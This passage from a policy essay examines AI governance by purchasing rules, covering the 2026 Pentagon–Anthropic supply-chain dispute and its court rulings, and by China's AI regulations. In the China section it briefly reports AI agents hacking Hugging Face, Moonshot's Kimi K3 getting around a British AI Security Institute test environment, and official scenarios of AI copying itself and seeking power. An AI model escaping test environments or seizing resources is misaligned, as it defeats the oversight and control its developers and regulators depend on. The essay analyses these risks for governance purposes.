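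| Canadian directive, 2019 | Fair automated decisions | The right to test a supplier's software |
| British guidance, since 2020 | Good purchasing practice | Advice on assessing risks |

None of these rules requires a supplier to show whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon or could escape human control. Like most public purchasing rules, they mainly protect the buyer and the people affected by its decisions. A welfare office that buys a chatbot has little reason to test it for knowledge of pathogens, even though the same model may be available to everyone.

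### Anthropic's two limits

In 2026 the American government used its purchasing power to remove a supplier's restrictions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts and describes most of them as undisputed. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and the Defense Department had given the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. Anthropic's usage policy for defence work was looser than its commercial one. It allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

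Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these limits. A supplier that suspected a breach could complain or go to court, much as a state can complain when another state breaks a treaty that has no inspectors.

In the autumn of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude as a condition of putting it on a new military platform. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered his officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he said, he might exclude it as a risk to the military's supply chain, or use the Defense Production Act, a law on essential supplies, to make it provide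 Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. His department then ordered its offices to remove Claude within 180 days.

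The Pentagon's case is partly about democratic control. Todd Blanche of the Justice Department wrote that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. On this view, the law already sets the limits, and a supplier that adds its own gains an unelected say in military operations.

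Officials also worried that Claude might fail during military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company had proposed that the department call it in real time to ask for an exception. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Before the department acted, Amodei told it that Anthropic had no objection to that use. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argues that a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses creates "operational uncertainty" (Thayer, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, 2026).

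Anthropic answered that it based its limits on what it knew about its own product. It did not think Claude was reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people. On surveillance, it argued that AI allows things that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not be enough. It also offered to help the department switch suppliers. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) paraphrases its lawyer as later saying that a government that finds a model unsuitable "can just not buy it".

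The Pentagon and Anthropic mostly agreed on how to use Claude at the time, but disagreed about who should decide how it might be used later. A requirement that uses be lawful does little to limit autonomous weapons, because no treaty bans them and the Pentagon's own directive allows them after a review that the Pentagon can change. But if every supplier had its own list of forbidden uses, a commander would have to know which company's rules applied to which tool. Congress could settle the question for all suppliers by writing limits into law, so that neither the Pentagon nor a company would have to trust the other.

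### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in both California and Washington on 9 March because only an appeals court in Washington can review a designation under one of the two laws. So far, one case has gone in Anthropic's favor and the other against it.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The 2010 law at issue concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system, and she found no basis for thinking that Anthropic would do so. The government had by then stopped relying on its claim that the company had a secret way into deployed models, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had not given the company a proper chance to respond beforehand.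 She set aside the designation and blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The government plans to appeal (Stanciuc, *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*, 2026).

On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. That designation rests on a 2018 law covering the risk of "any person" manipulating a product to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that this "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had shown that it could not switch off a deployed model. The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the department cannot keep using old versions for ever. It also found that Hegseth had excluded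 the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions on AI regulation.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the 2018 law as covering only hostile and deceptive acts because it lists manipulation alongside sabotage and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions. Anthropic had been open about its restrictions. Her reading seems better, because under the majority's reading almost any supplier that trains a model to refuse some requests could count as a security risk. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) similarly criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat.

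The evidence on the government's motive is more mixed. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." An official who feared sabotage is unlikely to have written that. But the email also gives some support to the majority's view that the department mainly wanted its contract term and would have forgiven Anthropic's opinions if the company had accepted the term.

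Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted on the legal site Lawfare that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them. Civilian agencies may use Claude, and contractors may use it in unrelated work.

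### How far the Pentagon's condition spread

The $200 million agreement gave the department little power over Anthropic. In its April order refusing to suspend the designation (reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), the appeals court cited a commentator who thought that walking away from the money might be the best marketing in Silicon Valley. The threat to Anthropic's business with other customers was much more serious. The company told the courts that the designation had cost it billions of dollars in business, far more than the agreement was worth. This is the company's own claim, but the appeals court accepted in its April order that some of the losses could be significant.

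Some buyers may avoid Anthropic even where no court requires it. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely (Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*). A contractor that uses Claude only for payroll may decide that keeping it is not worth the risk of a dispute with its largest customer. CCIA, a trade association, also complains of the uncertainty the ruling has created for contractors (*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026).

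The department's contract term has also started to spread. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, proposed a clause that would let the government use a supplier's AI for any lawful purpose. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The agreement reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

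The government still wanted Anthropic's technology. In April the company discussed its new Mythos model with White House officials, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency had begun to use it. Anthropic has kept its two limits. A supplier can refuse even a very large customer if that customer needs its product and other buyers stay, although few products are as hard to replace as a leading frontier model.

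### Shared conditions instead of a treaty

The AI purchasing rules spread mainly by imitation, as they did from Amsterdam to the EU, though the Pentagon used direct pressure. Only the Massachusetts law was part of a boomerang. Campaigners have had little to do with AI purchasing so far, perhaps because contract clauses attract less attention than laws. The EU's model clauses would be fairly easy for them to influence, since the buyers who maintain the clauses can add a term without a parliamentary vote.

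Contracts can be a good way to check compliance because the buyer can ask for test results, inspect the product and stop paying, all without a new regulator. They can also apply to foreign developers, if those developers want the sale. But purchasing rules are easy to reverse. The Trump administration replaced its predecessor's AI memoranda within eleven weeks of taking office, and Hegseth's memorandum changed the terms for every new defence contract at once. The White House Accord, whose promises of outside audits are voluntary, is no harder to reverse.

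No government has yet made its purchasing conditions depend on another's, so there is no mutual commitment. Governments could come closer to one by adopting a shared clause that requires the same safety report for any frontier model they buy. This would combine their buying power, as with the three small buyers in the example. Countries with AI safety institutes already have people who could write the clause and check the reports. The EU, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea all belong to the WTO's procurement agreement, which favours international standards, so an agreed testing standard would help protect the clause from a trade complaint. China has not joined that agreement, and its government could respond to a shared clause abroad by favouring its own developers at home.

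## China: domestic AI rules where foreign campaigners have little access

Other governments' fines, state laws and purchasing rules have little effect on a Chinese AI developer that sells mainly at home. China is the only country besides the United States with several companies close to the frontier. Domestic rules could therefore replace a treaty only if China had comparable rules of its own.

Foreign campaigners can do little to bring about AI rules in China, because a boomerang campaign needs local groups to work with. Since 2017, foreign NGOs with an office in China have had to register with the police and have an official Chinese sponsor, and the authorities closely control domestic groups too. An older forum post, *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, found that most participants in China's AI safety forums were expatriates or people living abroad, and that they mainly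 repeated or translated Western ideas. Yet China has had binding rules on AI since 2022, before the EU, and its leaders now warn in public about AI escaping human control.

### Binding rules about content

| In force since | Rule | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Provisions on recommendation algorithms | File the algorithm with the regulator; let users switch off personal recommendations; protect workers whom an algorithm schedules |
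| January 2023 | Provisions on "deep synthesis", such as deepfakes | Label synthetic media; get consent before altering someone's face or voice |
| August 2023 | Interim measures on generative AI | Use lawful training data; uphold "core socialist values"; pass a security assessment and file the algorithm |
| September 2025 | Measures on labelling AI content | Add visible labels and hidden ones in the file's data; platforms must check uploads |
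| January 2026 | AI clause in the amended Cybersecurity Law | The state must improve risk monitoring and supervision; few direct duties for developers |

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, led the work on the first four. The oldest duty is filing, which requires a company whose service can influence public opinion to tell the regulator what its algorithm does and assess the risks within ten working days of launch.

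A public chatbot must also pass a test set out in a 2024 technical standard. The developer prepares at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, from inciting subversion to discrimination and theft of trade secrets. Testers draw at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions it is supposed to refuse. But it may refuse no more than 5 per cent of a set of permitted questions, some of them about China's history and political system, so a developer can't pass by blocking every sensitive subject.

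This is a demanding test of what a chatbot tells the public, but it barely tests whether a skilled user could get help with a cyberattack or whether an agent would try to leave its test environment. The 2023 measures also exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China. The EU Act has a similar gap for models that stay inside a company.

Compliance Week, a trade publication, argues that China could close part of this gap without a new legal theory. Inspectors already collect information on training data, algorithms and safety controls, so a new standard could add dangerous capabilities to the same filing. Enforcement would still be a problem. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how treaties might fail in China, cites a 2025 study that called enforcement by the two leading regulators "selective and uneven", with campaigns that follow party and state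 priorities.

### Loss of control in guidance and promises

China's documents on dangerous capabilities are newer, and hardly any are binding. The most important is the AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2024 under the CAC's guidance. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report in the Straits Times (2026), describes the framework's main scenario, in which future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. The second version, published a year later, added a sudden leap in intelligence to the scenario, made "preventing loss of control" a principle, and recommended circuit breakers that people can operate.

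Chinese officials have repeatedly expressed concern about AI risks. China's 2025 national emergency plan put AI incidents in the same category as earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*. In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China and other agencies issued guidelines telling developers of AI agents to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour. In July Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control".

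China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns Western researchers against reading their own concerns into such language. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and in official use it often includes the party's hold on power. The warning is fair for the content rules but less convincing for the framework, because a self-copying AI that gathers resources is the scenario Western safety researchers describe and has nothing to do with censorship.

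In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek, also signed voluntary commitments, organised by a state-backed research academy, to set up safety teams and test their models for dangers. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* finds that these closely mirror the commitments companies made at the Seoul summit. The companies renewed their December commitments in July 2025, but without DeepSeek. AI Frontiers reports that, at that time, none of the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, and compliance elsewhere was patchy. The state-backed Shanghai AI Lab did better by publishing, with the consultancy Concordia AI, a plan for reducing frontier risks and the results of its own tests.

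China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025. It brings together most of the country's leading AI research institutions, but Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* calls it a loose network without a secretariat or executive body. It therefore could not test models as the British institute does, even if Chinese developers invited it to.

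Binding rules on these dangers may follow. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that on 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at China's economic planning agency, said the government would speed up work on a basic, comprehensive AI law. He also promised safety standards and ethical rules for the whole life cycle of AI. If "life cycle" includes training and internal use, the standards could cover the models that the 2023 measures exempt. But the State Council first put an AI law on its yearly legislative plan in 2023, and China still has not passed one.

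### How foreign ideas reached Beijing

The content rules came mostly from problems at home. In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes a "policy funnel" in which the bureaucracy turns public problems, party ideology and expert proposals into regulation. The party worried about the news app Toutiao because an algorithm, not an editor, chose which stories people read. Face-swap videos then drew officials' attention to deepfakes, Sheehan writes. The duty to protect workers followed a 2020 magazine exposé about food couriers who broke traffic laws to meet an algorithm's deadlines. Domestic journalists thus had an influence on the rules that no foreign NGO had.

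China's ideas about catastrophic risk developed with more foreign involvement. By early 2024 China and Western countries had held eight unofficial or semi-official dialogues on AI in about two years, though only two dealt mainly with frontier safety. In Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists agreed on "red lines" that no AI system should cross, including copying or improving itself without human approval, seeking power, and helping to build weapons of mass destruction. Six months later the first governance framework described an AI that copies itself and seeks power.

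The dates allow for influence, and the overlap in content makes it plausible. But Western researchers had been publishing the same scenarios for years, and Chinese officials could have read them without any dialogue. The dialogues probably mattered more because of who took part. Andrew Yao, perhaps China's most respected computer scientist, was one of the organisers. ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* reports that in July 2024 he and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu, publicly called for a Chinese institute that could join the growing international network. That month the party's Central Committee asked for "oversight systems" for AI safety, in a passage about threats to public safety.

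*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) credits those thinkers more than the ministries with creating the association. The association's founding is the best evidence of foreign influence in the Chinese case, because Yao and Zhang named the foreign model themselves. *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (DigiChina, 2025) adds that China had a motive, since other governments had left it out of the network and the association could help it get a seat.

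Party publications have since brought such ideas to a much larger audience. In July 2026, days after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, the website of *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, published *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (Zhong Yan 钟言, 2026), a commentary on who should take the blame when AI gets out of control. It retold the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of an AI that turns the whole planet into paper clips. It also quoted Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that humans lose control completely, and the AI scientist Yann LeCun's view that such fears are exaggerated.

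The journal went further in November, when it published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* by Qing Yuan (青原, 2026). Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals people did not intend and threaten human survival. In *Trump on superintelligence*, Thibodeau (2026) reports that Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Thibodeau adds that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view, and that Qing Yuan does not ask anyone to slow down.

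China's 2021 data protection law borrowed heavily from the EU's, but Chinese writers are less impressed by the EU's AI Act. Zhong Yan thinks that European strictness hampers innovation and that American reliance on the market neglects safety. "The 'Brussels Mirage'" is a critical study of the Act in a new journal from Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026). Influence has also gone the other way. Sheehan cites an April 2023 Reuters report that the US Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, was pushing for AI rules after China had acted.

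Foreign influence is therefore easiest to see in the measures that bind companies least. The framework's scenarios, the company commitments and the association all have close foreign counterparts, while the rules that carry penalties grew out of Chinese politics.

### The spiral model and state security

China's record on loss of control over AI does not follow the phases of the spiral model. Its government signed the Bletchley declaration in 2023 and added the risk to its own framework the next year, without a long period of denial first. No foreign government had offered China a reward for doing so or threatened it with a penalty for refusing.

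The association comes closest to a tactical concession, since it appeared just as diplomats gathered in Paris and China gave up little to improve its standing. In the model, concessions give domestic critics room to organise, but the Chinese experts who warn about AI already had positions at state universities and academies. They gained influence by advising officials, so they did not need the "boomerang" of foreign pressure on their government. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences joined Western scientists in signing a 2023 statement that AI poses a risk of extinction. In February 2026 he argued for putting safety first in an interview with a *People's Daily* commentator, which China Daily published in English as *Superintelligence development* (2026).

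A competing explanation is that the Chinese state regulates AI to protect itself. This accounts for the content rules almost completely, and for much of the other regulation. On 13 September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously endanger China's infrastructure, and called for stronger AI security. The government also has its own reasons to fear AI that seeks power, because it tolerates no rivals.

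But self-interest does not explain how officials knew which dangers to look for. They got the idea that an AI might copy itself or deceive its makers from a literature written mostly abroad. Most likely, Chinese scientists learned about the danger partly from foreign colleagues, and officials listened because it threatened something they already cared about. In policy diffusion terms, this is learning, with some imitation in the company commitments. On this account, foreign scientists played a modest role and foreign campaigners hardly any.

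### Restraint without a mutual promise

China's rules serve one function of a treaty that European and American rules cannot, which is to govern Chinese developers in their home market. They also give a state body the power to inspect those developers. How long they last depends on the party, which can tighten or relax enforcement without changing the text. The rules contain no commitment to other countries. China takes part in international standards committees and has led work on 78 AI standards, according to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026), but its votes on those committees do not bind it.

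In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan proposes that the two countries pursue "AI safety in parallel", an approach he describes as modest and pragmatic but vital. Each would reduce the dangers from its own developers without waiting for a treaty. Whether this can work depends on how much a measure burdens the country that takes it.

Suppose a safety test sets a country back 10 in money and delay, but saves it 15 by preventing accidents at its own companies. Each country should require the test whatever the other does. Now suppose a country that pauses a risky line of research loses 30 in advantage, but reduces the danger to both countries by 20 each. A country that pauses alone loses 10, while its rival gains 20. If both pause, each gains 10, but each would gain 20 by letting the other pause alone. Parallel rules can therefore deliver the test, but a pause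 also requires each side to have some reason to believe the other will keep to it.

Nearly all the rules now in force in either country resemble the test. In *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, Sheehan points out that Chinese AI companies took off after Beijing regulated AI, so such rules need not hold companies back. However, the Chinese rules dealt mainly with content, so their record provides little evidence of how limiting what a model can do would affect companies.

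Neither side has shown any sign of wanting to pause. When Anthropic called for slower AI development, the state newspaper *Global Times* attacked the idea as a Cold War tactic. According to Thibodeau, the Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", although the scientists in Beijing had drawn a red line at AI that improves itself without human approval. Qing Yuan opposes imposing a single regulatory template and would start cooperation with less sensitive subjects, such as disaster relief and public health.

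If the two governments did want more, they would have to check on each other, and so far they could check rather little.

| Subject | What Americans could check in China | What Chinese officials could check in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Released models | Test open models directly | Test open models; closed ones only where they can get access |
| Rules and filings | Public lists of registered algorithms and approved services | Safety frameworks and risk assessments that California makes companies publish |
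| Accidents | Whatever Beijing reports | Company disclosures and whatever Washington reports |
| Training runs and unreleased models | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |

China's preference for open models makes its AI easier to inspect than its political system would suggest. In August 2026, for example, researchers reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had got around a test environment belonging to the British AI Security Institute, a discovery that did not require Beijing's permission. A pause in research would be harder to verify, because satellites can show only that a data centre exists, not what its chips are computing.

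During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the US and China agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both official texts, which are almost identical except that the White House says "super intelligence" where Beijing says "AI". Neither text defines an incident, so each side can decide what to report. An OpenAI-style escape might count, but so might any serious software failure.

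After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Trump spoke of "joint guardrails". Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. In Geneva that same week, American diplomats proposed optional guidelines on autonomous weapons, and at the Shenzhen summit Trump opposed global rules on AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

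According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, distrust over access and verification will probably limit the dialogue, but weak bureaucracies may be the more immediate problem. Neither country has a mature system for governing frontier AI, and several agencies on each side have overlapping powers. The incident channel is a low-effort way to find out whether they can manage more cooperation. If one government used it to report an accident that the other could not have discovered, that would be the first real evidence that either is willing to make a concession.
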